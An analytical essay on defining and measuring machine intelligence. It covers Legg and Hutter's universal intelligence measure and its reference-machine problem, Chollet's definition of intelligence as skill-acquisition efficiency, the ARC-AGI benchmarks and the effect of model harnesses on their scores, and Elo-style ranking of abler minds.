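Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any task fits this scheme, from solving a puzzle to winning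 a game.

Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, earns an average of 0.2 a round, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cutoff, Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually shrink, and the faster they shrink, the more early success matters.

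The agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its score.
- *μ* is an environment, and Σ means that you add up the results for every computable environment. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
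- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer will run the program, so you have to pick one, called the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Two strings of a trillion digits can differ greatly in this kind of complexity. If every digit is 0, the string is simple, because a very short program can print it by repeating one instruction. If the digits come from tossing a coin, the string is almost certainly extremely complex, because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

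There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Following this principle already earns points on IQ tests. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average when simple environments count for more. The weighting also avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when every possibility counts equally.

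Using many environments also reduces the role of luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person says yes, but on the thirteenth round he shoots anyone who does. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Low intelligence can be an advantage in this environment, but it rarely is in simple environments overall.

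The formula weights environments by how hard they are to describe, which can differ from how hard it is to succeed in them. A game could have a very complicated display and still give the maximum reward whatever the player does.

### How the measure ranks agents

Legg and Hutter use the formula to compare some simple agents. One that acts at random does badly, because it can't take advantage of any pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also gets a very low score, because it is superb in one fairly complex environment, which the formula gives little weight, and useless in nearly all the others.

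An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better than Deep Blue, since it can learn something in almost any environment. But it would fail in an environment that rewards it for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. Adding the last two rounds to the table fixes this.

The agent also needs to look ahead. Suppose it stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 16 times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, but one that considers the next two will climb.

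AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, and even if one could, it wouldn't be the best choice for every job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car that AIXI was driving, since it starts with no knowledge of roads. A much less general system with built-in knowledge of driving would be safer.

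Legg and Hutter don't say how people would rank on their measure. They note that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as "not feasible", because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. This would be a good objection to making a perfect score the goal of AI research, but it is a weaker objection to the measure, because an imperfect score can still be informative. The weights also mean that an agent can get most of the available points without doing well in the vast majority of environments.

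### Choosing the reference machine

The choice of reference machine causes a more serious problem. In a made-up example with only three environments, complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits give weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
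| **Complexity on one machine** | 3 | 5 | 8 | |
| A's weighted reward | 0.1125 | 0.0063 | 0.0008 | **0.120** |
| B's weighted reward | 0.0625 | 0.0281 | 0.0035 | **0.094** |
| **Complexity on another machine** | 5 | 3 | 8 | |
| A's weighted reward | 0.0281 | 0.0250 | 0.0008 | **0.054** |
| B's weighted reward | 0.0156 | 0.1125 | 0.0035 | **0.132** |

On the first machine, A is more intelligent. On the second, the shortest programs for the first two environments have swapped lengths, so B is more intelligent by a wide margin, even though neither agent has changed. Real programming languages differ in a similar way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that environments involving lists have short programs in a language like Lisp, which is designed for handling lists, while environments with logical rules have short programs in a language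 like Prolog, which is designed for logic.

Switching from one general-purpose computer to another can change the weights greatly, even though a well-known theorem limits how much it can change any complexity. One such computer can always imitate another if you give it a translation program, so the complexity can't change by more than the length of that program. A 100-bit translation program makes hardly any difference to a string whose complexity is a million bits. But the weights depend on complexity through a power of 2, so a difference of just 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

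Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For example, we can choose a machine that gives 99.9 percent of the weight to a single environment, where one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and every other first action leads to no reward. All other environments share the remaining 0.1 percent. If the total weight is 1, an agent that takes the right first action scores at least 0.999, and any other agent scores at most 0.001, however well it does in the other environments.

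A tester can choose a reference machine on which the right first action is to do nothing, so that an agent that never does anything gets nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, there is a machine that gives it a score that high. A tester can also choose a machine on which AIXI scores close to zero, by making its first action the wrong one. AIXI is guaranteed to be best only when the tester uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped create, is "entirely subjective".

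Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable environments are included, no agent is sometimes ahead of another and never behind, so the weights matter. If agent A seems to be ahead of agent B, there is a first point at which they act differently in a way that matters. Some environment rewards B's choice forever from then on and gives A nothing. That environment is computable, so it is one of those included, and B beats A in it.

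It is hard to rule out such a strange machine just by saying that nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how easily machines can imitate one another, and proved that his method gives no answer. You could require that the chosen machine be easy to imitate on some ordinary computer, but then you have to choose the computer.

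Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking could depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if testers used only simple machines. That may be true, but it is a guess about how sensible machines behave, and the formula alone doesn't guarantee it. Two researchers can both apply the definition correctly and still rank the same agents in opposite orders because they picked different machines. This is much like the disagreement over how to weight the ten abilities in an AGI score, except that here the choice of machine sets the weights implicitly.

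A related complaint is that a few very simple environments determine almost all of an agent's score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, would have about 95 percent of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also argues that complex environments hardly matter, but sets the limit at 100 bits, which almost all environments exceed. Being brilliant at a game whose rules take 1,000 bits to describe would therefore add practically nothing to an agent's score, and an agent that mastered such games but was careless with simple ones would score badly.

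### Other objections

**Nobody can compute the score.** To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to check all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell you which of those never stop running. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern that a program could use to compress it. They can't check for every pattern, so they use a collection of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed an obvious rule but passed every test, and it would count as random.

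This is a good defence of a definition that you can only approximate. It is less convincing while the reference machine is undecided, because two testers who keep improving their approximations could converge on different answers.

A computer can calculate some other measures of complexity. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed one that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that does the same job in 32 steps also has a complexity of 30, so a longer program can make up for its length by being faster. Because running time adds to complexity, the search for the least complex program doesn't have to wait forever for programs that never stop.

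**The measure ignores how much time and computing power an agent uses.** Legg and Hutter reject the requirement, found in some definitions of intelligence, that an agent cope with limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They accept that even Block's machine, with its gigantic table of stored replies, would be intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

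They seem to be right about the rat's brain but not about time. Unlike real environments, the ones in their scheme always wait for the agent, so a program that takes a century over each chess move scores as well as one that takes a second. Learning from few examples does raise an agent's score somewhat, since an agent that needs many examples misses rewards while it learns. François Chollet defines intelligence as this kind of efficiency.

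**The measure counts only reward.** An agent with no goals, or with goals of its own, will get a low score even if it understands its environment perfectly. Legg and Hutter answer that you couldn't observe the intelligence of an agent that never used it, and that such intelligence would have no practical consequences. They also point out that the reward can depend on anything, so the agent has to work out what earns it, as a dog does when learning which trick earns a treat.

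But an agent may have goals and still not care about the tester's reward, like the elephants that ignored the paint marks on their heads. Leike and Hutter note that an agent trying to get as little reward as possible needs to understand its environments just as well as one trying to get as much as possible. An agent with AIXI's abilities and the opposite aim would therefore get the lowest score, while an agent that acts at random would score somewhere in the middle. Universal intelligence measures how well an agent pursues one kind of goal, getting as much of the tester's reward as possible.

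### Turning the definition into a test

The earliest practical test in this tradition, the C-test, is older than the formula. José Hernández-Orallo designed it in the late 1990s, using letter sequences whose complexity he calculated with a version of Levin's measure. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the series a, z, y, x alternates with the series a, c, e, g. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 other researchers showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as evidence that sequences alone don't cover all of intelligence.

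Legg and Veness tried to estimate universal intelligence by testing agents in randomly generated environments. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random numbers. Each environment is a program, which a computer generates by choosing symbols at random until the program is complete. The program takes the agent's actions as input, and its first two outputs in each round are the reward and the observation. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simpler environments automatically get more weight.

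Some random programs run forever, so Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. The learning programs they tested scored in the order they expected. This is encouraging, but they used only one reference machine, chosen largely because it was easy to use.

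Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for a person, an ape, a robot or an alien, however clever or slow. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the agent, giving harder environments to one that does well, instead of using mostly very simple ones. It can also take account of time, which Legg and Hutter's measure leaves out.

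Hernández-Orallo also designed environments in which random actions earn zero reward on average and no action can trap the agent in permanent reward or permanent punishment. This excludes environments like the one Leike and Hutter used to give a high score to an agent that does nothing, but it means the measure no longer covers all computable environments. It also leaves out irreversible mistakes, which happen in real life, and avoiding them is presumably part of intelligence.

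### People against a simple program

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. Q-learning keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and updates it as it goes.

Each player moved between a few connected cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, repeated a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The researchers didn't tell the players which was which, and used neutral symbols so that people couldn't guess. The test had seven rounds, each with 3 to 9 cells, and 350 moves in total.

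The rewards ranged from −1 to 1. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did worse when the sequence of moves was more complex. The sample was small, but statistically any true advantage for people was probably no more than about 0.05. That is surprisingly little, given that the people were academics and Q-learning chooses its moves using a table of numbers.

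The comparison favoured the program in one respect. Before the test, the researchers had tried 400 settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and kept settings that worked well, while the people had only read the instructions. The test also left out several features of the full design, including how it adapts to the player and how it treats speed.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that these details explained the result. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test wasn't general enough. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a longer report on the experiments, attributes the problem partly to giving simple environments the most weight. When everything follows a short repeating pattern, people have little opportunity to use what they already know, cooperate or build on what they learned in the previous round.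 The researchers wanted future tests to offer more of these opportunities.

They may well be right, but judging a test this way is awkward for a measure that was supposed to be free of human bias. Legg and Hutter had suggested in advance that people might not score much higher than some learning programs. If researchers reject every test on which people do badly, people will score highest because of how the tests were chosen. But accepting the result means saying that a small table of numbers was about as intelligent as a lecturer, and hardly anyone would use the word that way.

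Legg and Veness suggest a compromise in which the reference machine resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and basic physics. Common real-life problems would then have short programs and count the most. A high score on such a test would be much better evidence of what an agent could do on Earth. But whoever built the machine would have to decide which parts of the world to include, and that choice could favor some agents over others.

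## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A test for all possible agents has to give some worlds more weight than others. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) chooses the human world, calling a human frame of reference legitimate and even necessary. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for every agent. His main complaint is that AI researchers look at how well a system does a task and ignore how it got good at it.

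If a woman plays excellent chess, you can safely assume that she is intelligent, because she had to learn the game, and whatever she used to learn it would help her learn other things. A chess program's skill may instead come from knowledge its programmers wrote in, or from practice on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet says that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or data, and that this skill is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

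### The terms of the definition

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula comes roughly to this:

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in question. The terms need some explanation.

- The scope is the set of tasks, along with the value we place on being good at each. For human-like intelligence, tasks that no person cares about have a value of zero.
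- Priors are what the system already has when it starts the task. Suppose the shortest program that solves the task is 1,000 bits long, and you could write it with only 300 more bits if you already had the system. Its priors are then 0.7.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while it practises, on the same scale. Repeating what it has already learned adds nothing.
- Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that works in practice also works in the test, and higher if the system has to go beyond it.

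Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest program that fits both points answers "true" for any number above zero. It fails on the next point, −0.1, where the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

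A chess program that starts out with a complete solution gets almost no credit under this formula, because it has nothing left to generalize. Nobody can calculate the score, since it depends on finding shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does. In practice, Chollet suggests comparing systems that start with similar knowledge to see which needs less experience to reach the same level.

### The slow learner

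Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4. The fast one needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4 (leaving out value and skill, which are equal). The slow one has to see the same information several times before learning it, and Chollet counts it each time until then. Its experience might therefore be 3.9, for a score of 0.4 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1. In Chollet's own example, a fast learner has absorbed everything after ten steps, while a slow one takes 100 and he counts all 100 against it.

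This seems right when both end up equally good. But a man might become a decent club chess player in 50 hours and never improve, while a woman takes 200 hours to reach that level and eventually becomes a grandmaster. He is about four times as efficient if the standard is club level, but he scores zero if it is grandmaster level, which he never reaches.

Chollet recommends a standard that everyone in the comparison can reach, which makes the man more intelligent, at least at chess. He calls the highest skill a system can reach its "potential", and says that comparing potential isn't comparing intelligence. Many people would say that the woman's ability to understand chess so deeply is part of her intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, suggests more modestly that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.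 Chollet could accept this, since he says that his definition is meant to be useful and isn't the "one true" definition.

### Puzzles you can't practise for

To test for this kind of intelligence, Chollet designed a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them takes only basic ideas about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and things that pursue goals. Chollet calls these ideas core knowledge and thinks people have them from birth or soon after.

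In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program scored about 20 percent by searching through combinations of hand-written steps. Language models did badly for years, until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. People need about five minutes per puzzle on it, compared with 30 seconds on the first set. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 percent on the first set and 95.8 percent on the second.

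Some of this progress may be skill gained through extensive training, which Chollet wanted to exclude. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that it gave Google's Gemini 3 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as arrays of numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, so unique puzzles are not enough to prevent practice.

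### Games without instructions

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects, and tried not to copy existing games. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

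Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet. It keeps the last 55 for its competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)<sup>2</sup>

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100 percent, one that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. In practice the last one would get nothing, because the foundation stops a model after five times the human median to save money. An AI that beats the human figure can earn up to 115 percent on a level, but no more than 100 percent on a game.

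Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose one model finishes all five but always takes twice as many actions as people do, while another matches people on the first three and then gets stuck. The first model scores 25 percent and the second scores 40 percent. Without the squaring, the first would score 50 percent and rank higher. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks 50 percent is too generous for such inefficient play, but in this example squaring also puts a model that can't finish the game above one that can.

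### Which humans?

At the launch in March 2026, the human figure was the second-best of about ten players on each level. In April, the foundation replaced it with the median player, which official scores have used since. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an early lucky guess could make the second-best result almost impossible to match. The same update raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent. The changes made little difference to the models' scores. The best of four leading models scored 0.37 percent under the old rules, according to The Decoder, and 0.50 percent in the revised paper.

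The median covers only players who completed the level. The foundation also says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In its data on the public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI used these records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48 percent. The newsletter writer Alberto said in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the records.

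A commenter called momom2 fairly complains that the contrast between "100 percent" for humans and under 1 percent for AI treats the two unequally. If a game counts as solvable by humans when two people out of ten finish it, the matching figure for AI would be the share of games that at least a couple of models can finish. But momom2 is too harsh in calling the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation picked its measure to get the result it wanted. Even 48 percent was far better than any leading model could do in March.

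### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

Two models released after the March tests, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they failed. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the incorrect assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter until the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game as Breakout.

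In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, and two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. OpenAI then investigated Sol's low score, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

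OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarise the older parts of the record when the record got too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The fair human comparison for 38.3 percent is OpenAI's estimate of 48 percent for the same games.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. By then the foundation was using two harnesses. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, which it calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer built, so Astra could keep its hidden reasoning and condense long histories. This is the difference behind Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for each setting of how much the model reasons:

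| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The setting made a large difference with the standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter, probably because with the adapter Astra didn't have to keep repeating its reasoning.

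In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent. The list doesn't state which harness each model used, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 used the Provider Adapter. The other two probably used it too, because the same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95 percent, and GPT-6 came close to that score only with the adapter.

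Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, also released in November, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on the original puzzles is therefore poor evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

### The model or its memory?

The explanation in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, would fit some harnesses well. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses for a few of the games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model got 0 percent with or without the harness. In such cases the researchers have done part of the thinking for the model, and their work doesn't carry over to new games.

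Memory features, by contrast, contain no strategy for any game, and developers also provide them for ordinary work. Astra got its 99.9 percent on games that OpenAI hadn't seen, and the model still had to work out the rules. The human testers also remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. If an experimenter wiped a person's memory after every move and left only some notes, a low score would show very little about how well that person learns. The standard harness was somewhat like the flat strings that gibbons couldn't pick up, because both hid an ability.

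The foundation has a reasonable argument for keeping the standard harness. The harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, and the model gets all the information it needs to solve the game, provided it writes down the right things. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should have it. In July, according to The Decoder, Chollet wanted to exclude custom-made harnesses but accept general settings if the tester reported them and their cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score, which seems the best solution, because someone choosing a model to work on a project for weeks needs to know how well it performs with its memory switched on.

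Perception may be a complication as well as memory, because the models receive each picture as text, while people see colours and shapes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 couldn't have reached 97.1 percent with the Duke harness if it had been unable to read the grid. That result shows that the model could read one game well enough with help, but not how much perception matters in the others.

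### The model or its preparation?

It is harder to find out how much the developers prepared their models. The foundation published three of the games in July 2025, so every model discussed here could have trained on games of the same type. The Decoder raised this question about Opus 5. Anthropic developed that model after the format was public, and it improved less on another set of private puzzles. The semi-private games are meant to differ from the public ones, so memorising the public ones wouldn't help much. But practice on thousands of similar games could teach a model useful habits, such as trying each key once and watching what moves.

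Specialised preparation can raise scores. In the 2025 preview competition, the best entry, by Tufa Labs, got 12.58 percent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took the gap between that result and human performance as a sign that AI couldn't learn on its own. In December 2026 Tufa Labs won the full competition with 72.56 percent, using a program that runs offline. The two competitions used different games, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. The winning program scored higher than Astra did with the standard harness, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is more generally intelligent than Astra.

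In its paper, ARC Prize describes the semi-private games as much harder than the public ones, but in its current testing policy it says the public ones are harder. Without knowing which set is harder, you can't tell whether a big drop in scores from public to private games is a warning sign of over-preparation.

Even so, preparation probably doesn't fully explain Astra's performance. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where things were and what each control did. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and suspects that Astra will have more trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

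### Does the goal keep moving?

The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and closed. Unlike in much of real life, the rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite way to win.

In April, the foundation had published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It treated failing the test as proof that AGI hadn't arrived, but didn't treat passing as proof that it had. This is consistent if passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, just as a lawyer must be able to read but needs other skills too. However, the argument requires the test to be accurate when AI fails it, and part of the failure turned out to come from the harness.

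Critics of AI have long been accused of moving the goal. The writer Pamela McCorduck used the term "AI effect" for the way people responded whenever a program did something clever, such as playing good checkers, by saying that it wasn't really thinking. Chollet replies that the critics were right about the programs. The intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to make a machine play checkers, and the program was only the product of that intelligence. In his view, no single skill could ever have shown that a machine was intelligent, so critics weren't moving the goal when they rejected each one as proof.

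That works for checkers programs but less well for ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet and his colleagues designed to measure learning. They define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and they can say that this definition has stayed the same while the tests have changed. They describe the gap they want to measure as "definitionally a moving target".

But they also choose tests that are, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, "easy for humans, hard for AI". If you keep only the tasks that machines fail, you will always find a gap, however small, so such a test can't show how much of human ability the gap covers. How long each test lasts may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. If designers can no longer find anything that ordinary people learn easily and AI doesn't, it will be hard to argue that the goal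 should move again.

### Is action efficiency the right cost?

The foundation used to expect that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. It now says this is true of brute-force methods but not of the leading models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. But the number of actions is only one measure of how efficiently a system learns. Chollet's 2019 paper also mentions computation, time, energy and risk. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't count a model's thinking, so a model could run through a million imaginary moves before each real one without lowering its score.

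Astra's score of 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The comparison is rough, because most of a tester's pay is for turning up, and the foundation estimates that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. People were far cheaper on either figure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost.

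There is still a good case for counting actions, because in many real tasks mistakes do more harm than extra thinking time. A doctor who finds the right drug after trying two is better than one who has to try ten, even if the first doctor thinks for longer. Computation also tends to get cheaper, while the number of drugs a patient can try remains limited.

Leaving out training is a bigger problem for anyone who accepts Chollet's definition. He divides by priors plus experience, but the number of actions reflects only experience of the game being tested. Everything a model learned before its first action counts as priors. The foundation tries to cancel this out by using games that need only core knowledge, but knowing many other games may still help. The human testers may have had this advantage too, since they were adults who had presumably played some games before, though far fewer than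 a model can practise on. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than the typical successful tester, but nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge each started with, so we can't tell whether Astra is also more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

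## Whether a less intelligent observer can recognise greater intelligence

People could compare Astra with human testers because anyone can see when a player finishes a game. It is less obvious how to assess a mind more capable than anyone who might test it.

In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy got a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, containing about a hundred theorems, mostly without proofs. Two other Cambridge mathematicians had reportedly turned Ramanujan away. Hardy proved some of the theorems with a lot of effort. He later wrote that others "defeated me completely", but he decided that they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to make them up. According to the mathematician Paul Erdős, Hardy later rated mathematicians' natural talent out of 100. He gave himself 25, his collaborator Littlewood 30, the German mathematician David Hilbert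 80 and Ramanujan 100.

Hardy did three different things: he recognised that another mind was abler than his, ranked several abler minds, and estimated how far apart they were. He had excellent evidence that Ramanujan was more talented than he was, and weaker evidence for putting Ramanujan above Hilbert. The 20 points he put between them are hard to interpret because talent has no agreed unit.

### The sceptical argument

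A sceptic could argue that even noticing is impossible:

1. To judge an answer, you have to be able to find it yourself.
2. A less intelligent mind can't find the best answers of a more intelligent one.
3. So the less intelligent mind can't judge those answers, and can't tell that the other mind is more intelligent.

The argument fits some cases well. If you don't know any Finnish, you can't tell a brilliant Finnish poet from a bad one. The second premise is also hard to deny, because finding answers that others can't is much of what people mean by being more intelligent.

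People can sometimes check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. At a meeting in 1903, the story goes, the American mathematician Frank Cole silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that this number had factors, but nobody had found them. Cole said it had taken him "three years of Sundays", but a patient child who knows long multiplication could check his answer in an afternoon.

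The argument also assumes that you have to judge the answers at all. Sometimes you only need to see who wins.

### Keeping score

Someone who has no idea why any chess move is good can still see that one player keeps beating another. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use to turn such results into a ranking. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and the formula for the score a player should expect is:

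expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − player's rating)/400</sup>)

If you lead your opponent by 400 points, the exponent is −1, so your expected score is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 100 gives 0.64. After the game, the federation adjusts your rating:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

*K* is 10 for top players, so one rated 400 points above an opponent gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a loss. A clerk who didn't know the rules of chess could use these two formulas to rank every player in the world.

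Elo ratings even measure, in a limited sense, how far apart two players are. If Anna leads Ben by 400 points and Ben leads Cara by 400, Anna should average 0.99 points per game against Cara, and you can check this by having them play. But the gap only predicts results, and doesn't measure how much more Anna understands about chess.

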